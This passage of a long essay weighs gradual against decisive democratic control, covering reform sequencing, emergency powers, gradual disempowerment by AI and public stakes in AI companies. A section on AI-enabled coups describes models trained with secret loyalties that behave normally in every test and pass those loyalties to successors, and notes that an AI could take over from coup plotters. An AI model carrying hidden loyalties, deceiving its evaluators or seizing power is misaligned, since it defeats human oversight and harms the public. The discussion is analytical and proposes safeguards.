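| In stages, if the first shows whether the package will work | 1.2 | 6 |
| In stages, if the first shows nothing | -4.4 | 2 |

At a 30% chance of success, voters would reject the package if they had to take it all at once (0.3 × 20 - 0.7 × 12 = -2.4). They might accept it in stages, because they could abandon it after a bad start and lose less (0.3 × 18 - 0.7 × 6 = 1.2). Dewatripont and Roland similarly find that gradual packages may be easier to start. But if the first reform reveals nothing, proceeding in stages only adds delay.

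After a good first result from a gradual programme, voters can finish the package or stay in an uncomfortable middle position. Finishing therefore looks better than it did at the start, which can help the programme continue. Dewatripont and Roland recommend ordering reforms so that each one creates supporters for the next. Hellman's early winners instead opposed the next one, so the value of going in stages depends partly on who gains from the first stage.

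Dewatripont and Roland also find that companies may invest more under gradual reform, since they have less reason to wait and see. In the working-paper version, they add that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. Supporters of rapid reform want to prevent reversals too. Roland explains in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that they hope to act while opposition is briefly weak and so limit what the next government can do.

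*On the speed of economic reform*, a statistical study of transition economies, uses simulations to compare gradual and rapid reform. It found that new reforms lowered growth at first, while reforms already in place raised it and attracted foreign investment. Reversing reforms also lowered growth. In the simulations, even a fairly small risk of reversal made gradual reform the better choice. However, Hellman found very few reversals in the early 1990s, so it is unclear how large that risk was in practice.

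### Owners who can stop investing

A gradual reformer also needs the co-operation of people who expect to lose from later steps. Luxemburg thought owners would attack democracy to protect their position, but they could also invest less. Both Marxist and neoclassical theorists have argued that the threat of lower investment forces every government under capitalism to protect the owners' essential interests.

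Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined that claim with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They found that it is false once a policy is in place. With the right taxes and transfers, owners will keep investing under almost any division of consumption between themselves and wage earners. But investment does fall when owners expect such a policy, before it takes effect.

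A tax on the profits that owners take out of their companies shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the tax is always 50%, and owners pay nothing on profits they reinvest. An owner with a profit of 100 can take out 50 after tax now, or reinvest it at 10% and take out 55 after tax next year. The reward for waiting is 10%, just as it would be without the tax. But if the tax is zero today and will be 50% next year, the owner can take out 100 now or 55 next year, and so has a strong reason to take the money now.

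A gradual programme could keep owners in this waiting period for decades. For example, a tax on withdrawals might start at zero and rise by five percentage points a year, while investments return 10%. At first, an owner can take out 100 now or 104.5 after tax next year, so reinvesting still pays. Once the rate reaches 50%, the owner can take out 50 now or 49.5 next year. Each rise is the same size, but the later ones discourage investment more, so the reform becomes harder as it nears its goal.

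This doesn't show that a sudden transfer would work better, because a democratic party has to campaign for its plan and a parliament has to debate it, which gives owners plenty of warning. A government could avoid warning them only by surprising voters as well. Gradualists have other options, such as subsidising investment during the change or setting the terms before most investors arrive, as Norway did with its waterfalls.

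### A state that needs its citizens less

Przeworski and Wallerstein were concerned with governments that depend on investors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the danger is that governments and companies will stop depending on ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately set aside the familiar story in which an AI suddenly seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
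2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one area to another, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and then grows richer under the new law.
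6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to meet their basic needs.

The third step matters most for gradual democratic control. States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and work in government. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this dependence encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and protesters can make a country hard to govern. A state with AI workers, AI officials and automated security forces would need much less consent from its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians could rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws until voters had little effect on any of this.

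Obvious remedies can add to the problem. For example, a government could relieve poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens who once supported the state with their taxes would then depend on it for money, so the state would gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to look for ways around any rule that requires expensive human involvement. They propose several protections, including limits on what AI may own and faster democratic procedures, but write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

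The main objection is that people will still own the AI systems. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition might keep those wages very low, or governments could tax them. The leaders of powerful states and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people unless the AI is misaligned. It offers a rough guess that outcomes in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong post about the paper, also thought concentrated power was more likely than everyone losing power.

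Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs, which is one reason to doubt that ownership is enough. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, argues that readers often accept the economic argument but avoid its consequences for the state. This doesn't prove the critics wrong, but it identifies a weakness in their main objection. Property is useful only while a state enforces the owner's rights, and the disempowerment argument is partly about why a state might stop enforcing them.

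This disagreement matters less for democratic control than it first appears. The essay accepts that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose work has no economic value. If a few hundred owners and officials keep their power and everyone else loses it, a programme that relies on voters to approve each new step has failed anyway.

The critics separately argue for gradualism on the grounds that a slow loss of influence gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better. A democrat could still object that people should keep the power to remove whoever makes the decisions, even if the decisions are good.

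### What evidence is there so far?

Kulveit and colleagues base part of their case on "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These states can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway, where democracy came before oil, shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, and suggests that accountable institutions should come before the new income. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so it doesn't closely resemble a country where AI does nearly everything.

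*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to serve citizens. (A token is a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes.) But a state living on such a tax would resemble the rentier states the paper warns about. An early law would have to raise the money and also give citizens some lasting control over it.

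Economists can track part of the process by measuring the share of a country's income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this share as stable at around 60% of US GDP for more than a century. A different measure, which covers US businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 52.8% for the following quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947.

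The fall in labor's share of US income fits the theory's prediction, but AI can't have caused most of it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who dates the start of the decline to 2001. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an economist's view that even recent productivity gains came before AI had much effect. A smaller share of income also doesn't show that governments pay less attention to workers, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

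*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, separates an individual's loss of control in a particular situation from the permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and suggests how the first might lead to the second. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they could still win, and important work would slowly drift away from what people want. This route is plausible, but the study doesn't show that it has happened.

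### Small steps that nobody adds up

Gradual control can go wrong even if voters keep all their power and approve every step. Suppose a country consists of three equal groups: parents, patients and pensioners. Each year for three years, parliament votes on replacing human officials with AI in the service that a different group needs most. Each law saves each of the other two groups one unit in taxes but leaves the affected group three units worse off, because its members can no longer find an official to deal with a complaint.

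| | Parents | Patients | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools law | -3 | +1 | +1 |
| Hospitals law | +1 | -3 | +1 |
| Pensions law | +1 | +1 | -3 |
| All three laws | -1 | -1 | -1 |

Each law passes by two groups to one, yet all three groups end up worse off, and everyone would have voted against the laws as a package. They can't repair the damage one law at a time. Repealing the schools law would help parents but leave the other two groups worse off by 1 each, so the repeal would lose by two to one. A proposal to repeal all three laws together would pass unanimously. Bernstein and Popper valued small steps because people could correct them, but here a correction works only if it is as large as the accumulated mistake.

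The groups might avoid this by bargaining if they foresaw the whole sequence, but that may be difficult with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people and institutions could hand over one decision after another because the AI seemed more capable or reliable each time. Each choice might be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. People would then lose their actual influence even though they kept their formal authority. The paper calls this loss of influence permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain it.

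The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a similar build-up of harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. None is catastrophic alone, but together they leave society so fragile that one more shock could cause it to collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both this account and *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. It argues that people interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight back, so a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely. It also predicts that some of the greatest upheavals will come from people's reactions to AI they think is coming.

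Sweden's rejection of the wage-earner funds supports this reply up to a point, but Meidner had told Swedes where his plan was heading. When thousands of offices and companies each hand a few decisions to AI, no one has to publish how many decisions have been handed over in total.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated legislation has become. Governments could calculate these figures themselves, and a parliament could publish them regularly and vote on the overall direction as well as on each new law. In the example of the three groups, only the vote on the overall direction lets people undo the damage.

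## Can a decisive intervention remain democratically accountable?

One large vote could repair the damage from the three small laws because there was still a parliament to hold it. But a decisive act can weaken or abolish the body that could otherwise reverse it. How accountable the act is therefore depends on who authorises it, who can stop it midway and who can undo it afterwards. Luxemburg, who had argued for revolution for twenty years, raised these questions about the Russian Revolution.

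### A revolutionary's case against the Bolsheviks

Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power in the autumn of 1917. They had spent months demanding a Constituent Assembly, an elected body that would write a constitution, and attacking the previous government for delaying it. The election took place within weeks, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote. In January 1918 they dissolved the Assembly after it had met for a single day. Luxemburg was in a German prison at the time. That summer she wrote an unfinished manuscript, which was first published in 1922, after her death, according to the socialist magazine Tempest.

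*The Russian Revolution* (Luxemburg 1922) defends the seizure of power. Luxemburg thought Russia's only alternative had been a military dictatorship, and she mocked German socialists for believing that revolutionaries need a majority before they act. In her view, a party won its majority by acting boldly. She therefore did not ask for a mandate in advance, but she insisted that the public be able to judge and correct its new rulers from the first day.

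Leon Trotsky defended dissolving the Assembly on the grounds that it was out of date. The Socialist-Revolutionary party had moved left, but three-quarters of the names on its list still belonged to its right wing, and many peasants had voted before they knew what had happened in the capital. Luxemburg found this convincing but concluded that the Bolsheviks should have called new elections at once, whereas Trotsky concluded that elected bodies in general are too slow for a revolution.

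She replied that public pressure changes representatives between elections. Her main example was England's Long Parliament, which at first knelt to Charles I and later executed him. This is weaker evidence than she suggests because, as she mentions elsewhere in the manuscript, the army had expelled the more moderate members before the trial.

Her main argument is about mistakes:

1. No party has a finished plan for a socialist economy. Its programme mostly lists things to abolish.
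2. A government can abolish things by decree, but it has to build new ones by experiment, and some experiments will fail.
3. The failures come to light only if the people living with them can publish, meet and vote.
4. A government that silences those people therefore loses its means of correcting itself.

Popper later used much the same argument against revolutions in general, but Luxemburg concluded from it that a revolution needs more freedom than an ordinary government, because it attempts more. "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently," she wrote, and she defended this as a practical necessity rather than a matter of abstract justice. She predicted that without such freedom only officials would remain active in public life, and a dozen leaders would rule while selected workers came to meetings to applaud. By the early 1920s Russia was a one-party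 state that had banned organised factions even within the ruling party.

Rosa Luxemburg thought the Bolsheviks were right to use force to break the resistance of officials and professionals who boycotted the new government and crippled the railways and the post. But she objected to turning specific measures into general, lasting rules. The new voting law, for example, gave the vote only to people who lived by their own labour, when industry was collapsing and many workers could find no work. She blamed much of what had gone wrong on the war and the German occupation, and thought the real danger would come if the Bolsheviks presented these emergency measures as a model for everyone else.

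Luxemburg never explains what the Bolsheviks should have done if new elections had also gone against them. *Rosa Luxemburg, "The Russian Revolution"* (Clark 2018) describes a continuing dispute among historians over whether she later changed her mind about the Assembly. In December 1918, in *The Election of the Constituent Assembly* (Luxemburg 1918), she called the plan for a German national assembly counter-revolutionary and wanted her supporters to use the election to fight it. But by then she was defending workers' and soldiers' councils, and her argument about correcting mistakes applies to councils as much as to parliaments.

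### How constitutions limit emergency powers

Emergency provisions in constitutions are meant to enforce Luxemburg's distinction between temporary and permanent measures. About 90% of constitutions contain such provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguish two main models of emergency powers. In the older one, from the Roman republic, the senate could ask a consul, one of the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator when the city was in danger. The consul could not name himself, so the person who declared the emergency did not gain power from it. A dictator served for at most six months and was supposed to restore the existing constitution, not write a new one.

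Some modern constitutions let the same person declare an emergency and exercise the emergency powers. Article 16 of France's constitution gives both roles to the president. Charles de Gaulle used it in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months. A 2008 amendment requires France's Constitutional Council to review the use of these powers after 60 days. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60% of the members.

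In the second model, the legislature passes an ordinary law that gives the government extra powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that established democracies now mostly use this model. Courts can review the law and the legislature can amend it, but it can quietly become permanent. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020.

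The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how a legal check on the president can fail. A president who declares an emergency gains powers contained in other laws. Weitzman (2021), in *Back to Good*, examines the emergency that Donald Trump declared in 2019 to build a wall on the Mexican border, which relied on two such laws. Congress voted twice to end it, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge, but the 2020 election ended the emergency before the court could rule, and it cancelled the arguments after Joe Biden took office.

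### How often do the powers outlast the emergency?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. If the risk in a normal year were 4%, it would be 7% in an emergency year. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. It also compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies, so the estimated increase probably overstates the harm done by emergency powers themselves.

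Democratic decline is also different from a power outlasting its purpose, for which the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a 2020 briefing from a research institute that measures democracy, warns that leaders often keep emergency provisions after the situation improves. It cites the Hungarian law of March 2020 that let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended those powers in June, but the government declared a new emergency that November as the pandemic returned, and another in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

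Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, blames the survival of these powers more on poor constitutional design than on a lack of political will or judicial courage. Better design would surely help, but a 2026 Israel Democracy Institute analysis of five formerly stable democracies found that leaders also used equivalent powers that the law didn't classify as emergency powers, or merely talked as if there were an emergency. A time limit on emergency powers wouldn't prevent either practice.

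The Recursive, a news site, contrasts two recent cases. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022. The constitution allows an emergency to last only 30 days at a time, but Bukele's party controls the legislature and has repeatedly extended it. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours they had voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn. The law required him to obey the vote, but the members could hold it only because many soldiers hesitated and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag the members out.

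### Should experts decide instead?

Some decisions may be too technical or too urgent for elected bodies, a problem that worried the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl for over thirty years. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, part of which he gave as a lecture in Chile, published as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985).

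Dahl uses the word "guardians" for rulers chosen for superior knowledge and character, an idea that he traces to Plato and Confucius. He also finds it in Lenin's theory that a party with special knowledge of history should lead the workers. The case for guardians of nuclear weapons goes like this:

1. Decisions about nuclear weapons are extremely complicated, and a mistake could kill millions.
2. Good decisions require moral understanding, technical knowledge and a sincere wish to serve the public.
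3. Most citizens lack the technical knowledge and have no time to acquire it.
4. A society can find or train a few people who have all three qualities.
5. Therefore those people should decide.

Dahl mainly attacks the fourth premise. Whether a country may threaten to kill civilians to prevent a war, or should ever surrender to avoid one, is a moral question. He sees no reason to think weapons specialists answer it better than anyone else, and their work may even dull their moral sense.

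They also make technical mistakes. American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of North America's air defences had no reliable emergency power supply.

Expertise helps least with choices between risks. Dahl imagines one strategy under which nuclear war is unlikely but would kill nearly every American, and another under which war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If the chances of war are, say, 1% and 3%, the expected death toll is about 1% of the population under the first strategy and 0.75% under the second. The second has the lower expected toll but makes war three times as likely, and only the first could end the country. An expert might improve the estimates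 but could not tell Americans which of these outcomes they should be more willing to risk.

Dahl's other main objection is that citizens would give power to guardians permanently and could recover it only by revolution, whereas in a democracy they can take back the authority they delegate to officials. He adds that dictators who claim to be guardians tend to receive distorted information because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. He also argues that nobody has found a reliable way to choose guardians or dismiss bad ones. He accepts that voters make mistakes but, like Bernstein and Luxemburg, thinks they can learn from them.

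This last argument doesn't help with a mistake that nobody survives. Dahl's strongest point is that technical advisers should not have the final say, but he doesn't show how citizens could control a decision that must be made in minutes. No nuclear state has really solved this problem. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, Sterre van Buuren points out that American presidents have had sole legal authority to launch since 1945, and that in 1974 Richard Nixon boasted that he could kill millions of people with one telephone call. Van Buuren's longer article, *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, identifies the main obstacles as secrecy, the concentration of power in the executive and the difficulty of agreeing on strategy in advance. It concludes that no theory of nuclear strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

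### Seizing power with AI

Even Nixon needed officers to pass on the order and crews to fire the missiles. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence on other people. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses how coups work with and without AI in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Someone planning a traditional coup has to persuade part of the army to join and the rest not to resist. The paper describes three ways AI could make this easier.

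The first is to replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader. A head of state might procure military robots that are loyal to that leader personally and obey even illegal orders. Similar systems could replace the civil servants who would otherwise refuse to carry out a purge or would leak the plans to the press.

A company's chief executive, or a few engineers, could build a secret loyalty into an AI system by training it to behave normally in every test while serving them. Companies increasingly use AI to build newer AI, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. If an army later bought these systems, it would unknowingly be arming AI that serves someone else.

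The third is exclusive access. If AI automates AI research, one project might pull far ahead of the rest, and a few people inside it could direct the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers. Nobody outside the project would have comparable capabilities to detect or resist a plot.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against all three. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup and to put the law above any individual, including the head of the company. Independent teams should search models for hidden loyalties, and security should be tight enough to stop even senior staff from tampering with training. Several institutions should have access to the most capable systems, and armies should buy from more than one developer. They recommend starting now, so the rules are in place before AI can help much with a coup.

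These measures are sensible, but most of them rely on companies and governments to limit their own leaders. Researchers also haven't solved the technical problem of searching for secret loyalties. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, warned that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup makes it much easier for the AI to take over from them.

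### Why a promise to return power might not hold

A company or government that carried out a pivotal act might sincerely promise to hand power back afterwards. Whether it did so would depend partly on whose help it would need to keep power instead.

Suppose a leader who stays on illegally gains 10 if the attempt succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, because failure means prison. Leaving on time is worth 0. The attempt fails if any essential helper refuses, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. With n helpers, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.8ⁿ, so staying on is worth 30 × 0.8ⁿ − 20 on average.

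| Essential helpers | Chance that nobody refuses | Average result of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | -16.8 |
| 5 | 33% | -10.2 |
| 2 | 64% | -0.8 |
| 1 | 80% | +4 |
| 0 | 100% | +10 |

A purely selfish leader keeps a promise to give up power if he needs ten people, but not if he needs nobody. Whether he meant the promise makes no difference, because he would face the same temptation later. Some leaders do resist. The Roman general Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit and a loyal army, but gave up the office voluntarily. Julius Caesar, in a similar position a generation later, had himself made dictator for life.

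Soldiers don't decide independently whether to obey. Each watches the others, which is why plotters try to look as if they have already won. AI systems could be far more alike than soldiers. A thousand copies of one model, given the same order under the same conditions, would probably all obey or all refuse, so they count as at most one helper who could refuse. If their training makes them reliably refuse illegal orders, they might guard a constitution better than soldiers do. But they provide no independent check on a leader who controls that training.

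### A test for decisive acts

A decisive act is easier to hold to account if it has a mandate beforehand, if more than one body must carry it out, if the powers expire, and if the public can see the evidence for it. The table applies these four conditions to three historical acts and to a pivotal act in which a laboratory disables its rivals.

| Act | Prior mandate | Divided execution | Expiry | Public evidence |
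|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Panic Act, 1906 | Yes, an elected parliament passed it | Yes, parliament, ministers and courts | Parliament later replaced it | Yes |
| Dissolution of Russia's Constituent Assembly, 1918 | No, most voters had chosen other parties | No | No | Little, and the press was soon censored |
| South Korea's martial law, 2024 | Only a general power in the constitution | Yes, the assembly could end it and soldiers held back | It ended within hours | Yes, much of it on live television |
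| A laboratory disabling its rivals | No | No, if AI does the work | No, if the rivals can't recover | Only what the laboratory releases |

The laboratory fails largely because it has set itself a task that depends on surprise. Such an act can't go to a public vote first, since rivals would hear about it and, as Critch warned, might rush to act first. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by voting in advance on what kind of act to allow and under what conditions, keeping only the timing secret. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that the public should vote even earlier, on whether anyone builds AGI at all, and that a company that merely invites public input still controls the agenda. But a vote in one country gives no mandate from the rest of the world, which a pivotal act would affect just as much.

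Dividing the execution of an intervention among several bodies takes time and can block a justified act. Suppose a single body approves 90% of justified acts and 30% of unjustified ones. If three such bodies must all agree and judge independently, they approve 73% of the justified acts (0.9³) and only about 3% of the unjustified ones (0.3³). This trade-off is worthwhile when a wrongful seizure of power is the main danger, but not when hesitation would be fatal. Dividing the execution works only if each body controls something the others need, such as the chips or the passwords. Three committees that all rely on one company's AI for advice may not be judging independently.

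It is hardest to put an expiry date on powers whose purpose is meant to be permanent. A Roman dictator could win a war and then give up office. Amadori and colleagues note that a leader in AI who forcibly stopped every other programme would make its dominance permanent, so it would keep its actual power after its legal authority ended. A pivotal act that needs years of enforcement has the opposite problem, because the danger could return as soon as the powers lapse. The best compromise might be regular renewal by an independent body, with a larger majority required after the first renewal, as in South Africa. Meanwhile, the inspectors would still hold monitoring powers that they could abuse.

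Even an honest actor would struggle to show that its intervention was necessary. If the intervention succeeds, the catastrophe never happens, and nobody can prove afterwards that it would have. A needless intervention could look exactly the same. The actor could reduce this difficulty by lodging its evidence with a court or a foreign government before it acts, to be published on a fixed date. This safeguard would offer little protection if the actor had by then gained the power to overrule the court.

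## Should the public take its stake in AI companies at once or by degrees?

In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a decisive intervention that would leave Congress, the courts and elections in place. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would move half of every large American AI company into a public fund about three months after becoming law. OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. Others would rather tax AI companies each year, or study the idea first.

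### What the bill would do

The tax would fall on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Each company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury exactly half of the company. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the Treasury. It would lose no cash and its owners would keep their shares, but those shares would represent half the company instead of all of it. Meidner's plan would have taken about 35 years to reach half ownership of a typical Swedish company.

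Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would then cast the fund's votes and choose members of each company's board. The president would pick the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

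With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not force one through against united opposition. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article, Sanders wanted the government to be able to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". In a company with many small shareholders, the commission could also pass proposals on its own, because some of those shareholders never vote. If the holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the commission would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

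### Where the $1,000 would come from

The senator's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current share values. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, partly on direct payments to everyone in the country:

> 0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion
>
> $350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

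Sanders told reporters that this money would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, so to give the fund $350 billion a year, companies worth $14 trillion would have to pay out $700 billion, with the rest going to private shareholders. If they paid out 1% of their value instead, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

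Selling shares would raise more money, but selling 5% of them every year would halve the public's holding in about 14 years. Under the bill, no payout may require selling shares.

Congress would also have to approve the spending each year, so the payment could vary. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, and Alaska's payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. According to the press release, the companies would bear any losses if their value dropped. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but they would still fall along with everyone else's. If share prices halved, a 5% payout would be worth about $500 a person.

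Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

Americans seem keener than Congress on taking a public stake in AI companies. Most think the companies should hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). The companies have not yet run a long campaign against the idea, like the one that helped turn Swedes against the wage-earner funds.

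### Smaller stakes and slower schemes

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1% to 5%, which the company had been discussing with White House officials for over a year.

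If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5% stake, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and a 5% payout would come to roughly $100 a person. The government would have too few votes to block anything by itself.

*Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that the investor Brad Gerstner has suggested companies voluntarily give up a small stake for the government to distribute to the people. If people received the shares themselves, they could sell them. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the early 1990s, and the buyers gained control of the companies.

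In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy paper that Sanders quotes in support of his bill. The paper offered national wealth funds with stakes in AI only as one option to study, for a future in which AI disrupts work very quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments would probably need to provide long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Such taxes would give the public money but no votes in the companies, and Congress could change the rate every year.

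A still more cautious bill from the Office of Rep. Morgan McGarvey (2025) would set up a 25-member commission to study whether the United States should have a national wealth fund. In February 2025, President Donald Trump had ordered his administration to plan such a fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. Trump has since said that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public.

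Congress could also take the same half of each company gradually. If each company issued the public new shares equal to 7% of its existing ones every year, the public would own about half after ten years (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 2). Voters would have five congressional elections in which to stop or change the scheme. Sanders's 2019 plan for workers' funds would have worked similarly, at 2% a year.

| Proposal | Who decides | How fast control moves | What people could reverse |
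|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Congress, then seven commissioners | Half the votes after about 90 days | The shareholding, by a new law; the break-up of companies, with difficulty |
| 7% a year in new shares | Congress | Half the votes after about ten years | Future share issues easily, past ones by a sale |
| Altman's 5% | The companies and the White House | Very little ever moves | The government could sell its stake |
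| Gerstner's gift | The companies | None moves to the government | Very little once people had sold their shares |
| Taxes to fund incomes | Congress | None | The tax rate, in any year |
| McGarvey's study | Congress, after a report | None until another law | Everything |

The gradual share issue gives people the most chances to learn from mistakes while still ending in substantial control. But owners would have ten years' notice, and Przeworski and Wallerstein found that investment falls when owners expect a costly policy that has not yet taken effect. Altman's proposal would be easy to start because it threatens the companies so little, but it includes no step toward a larger stake.

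A small stake could even make later control harder. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned 5% of the companies would lose money whenever it passed a rule that reduced their value, and the stake would give it almost no power over them.

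### Does the public have a claim?

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without paying for them. He concludes that AI is a public resource and that the public should share in the wealth it produces.

In *Collective Ownership of AI*, the political philosopher Markus Furendal separates arguments from justice, such as the claim that AI depends on collective labour, from arguments about democracy. The two kinds of argument support different policies.

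If people deserve something because their work trained the models, a payment would satisfy that claim without giving them votes. It is also unclear why they should get half, when engineers, chips and investors' money contributed to the models too. The training data also came from people outside the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model has as good a claim as a novelist in Vermont, but the fund would pay only people in the United States.

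The democratic argument is that a few executives are making decisions that will change everyone's lives, so the people affected should have power over those decisions. This supports giving the public votes more directly than giving them payments, and it would apply even if the companies had paid for all their training data. It leaves open whether the public needs to own anything, since governments already control airlines and drug companies through regulation. Ownership might add something regulation lacks, such as a public representative present when directors discuss a plan before carrying it out.

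### The argument on the left

In 2026, socialists disagreed about public ownership of AI. Dustin Guastella and Ben Burgis favour it, while the economist Cecilia Rikap objects that ownership is not control. In earlier work she described how Amazon, Microsoft and Google steer AI start-ups they do not own, for example by funding them and supplying their computing power. Conversely, a government could own AI companies without being able to steer them.

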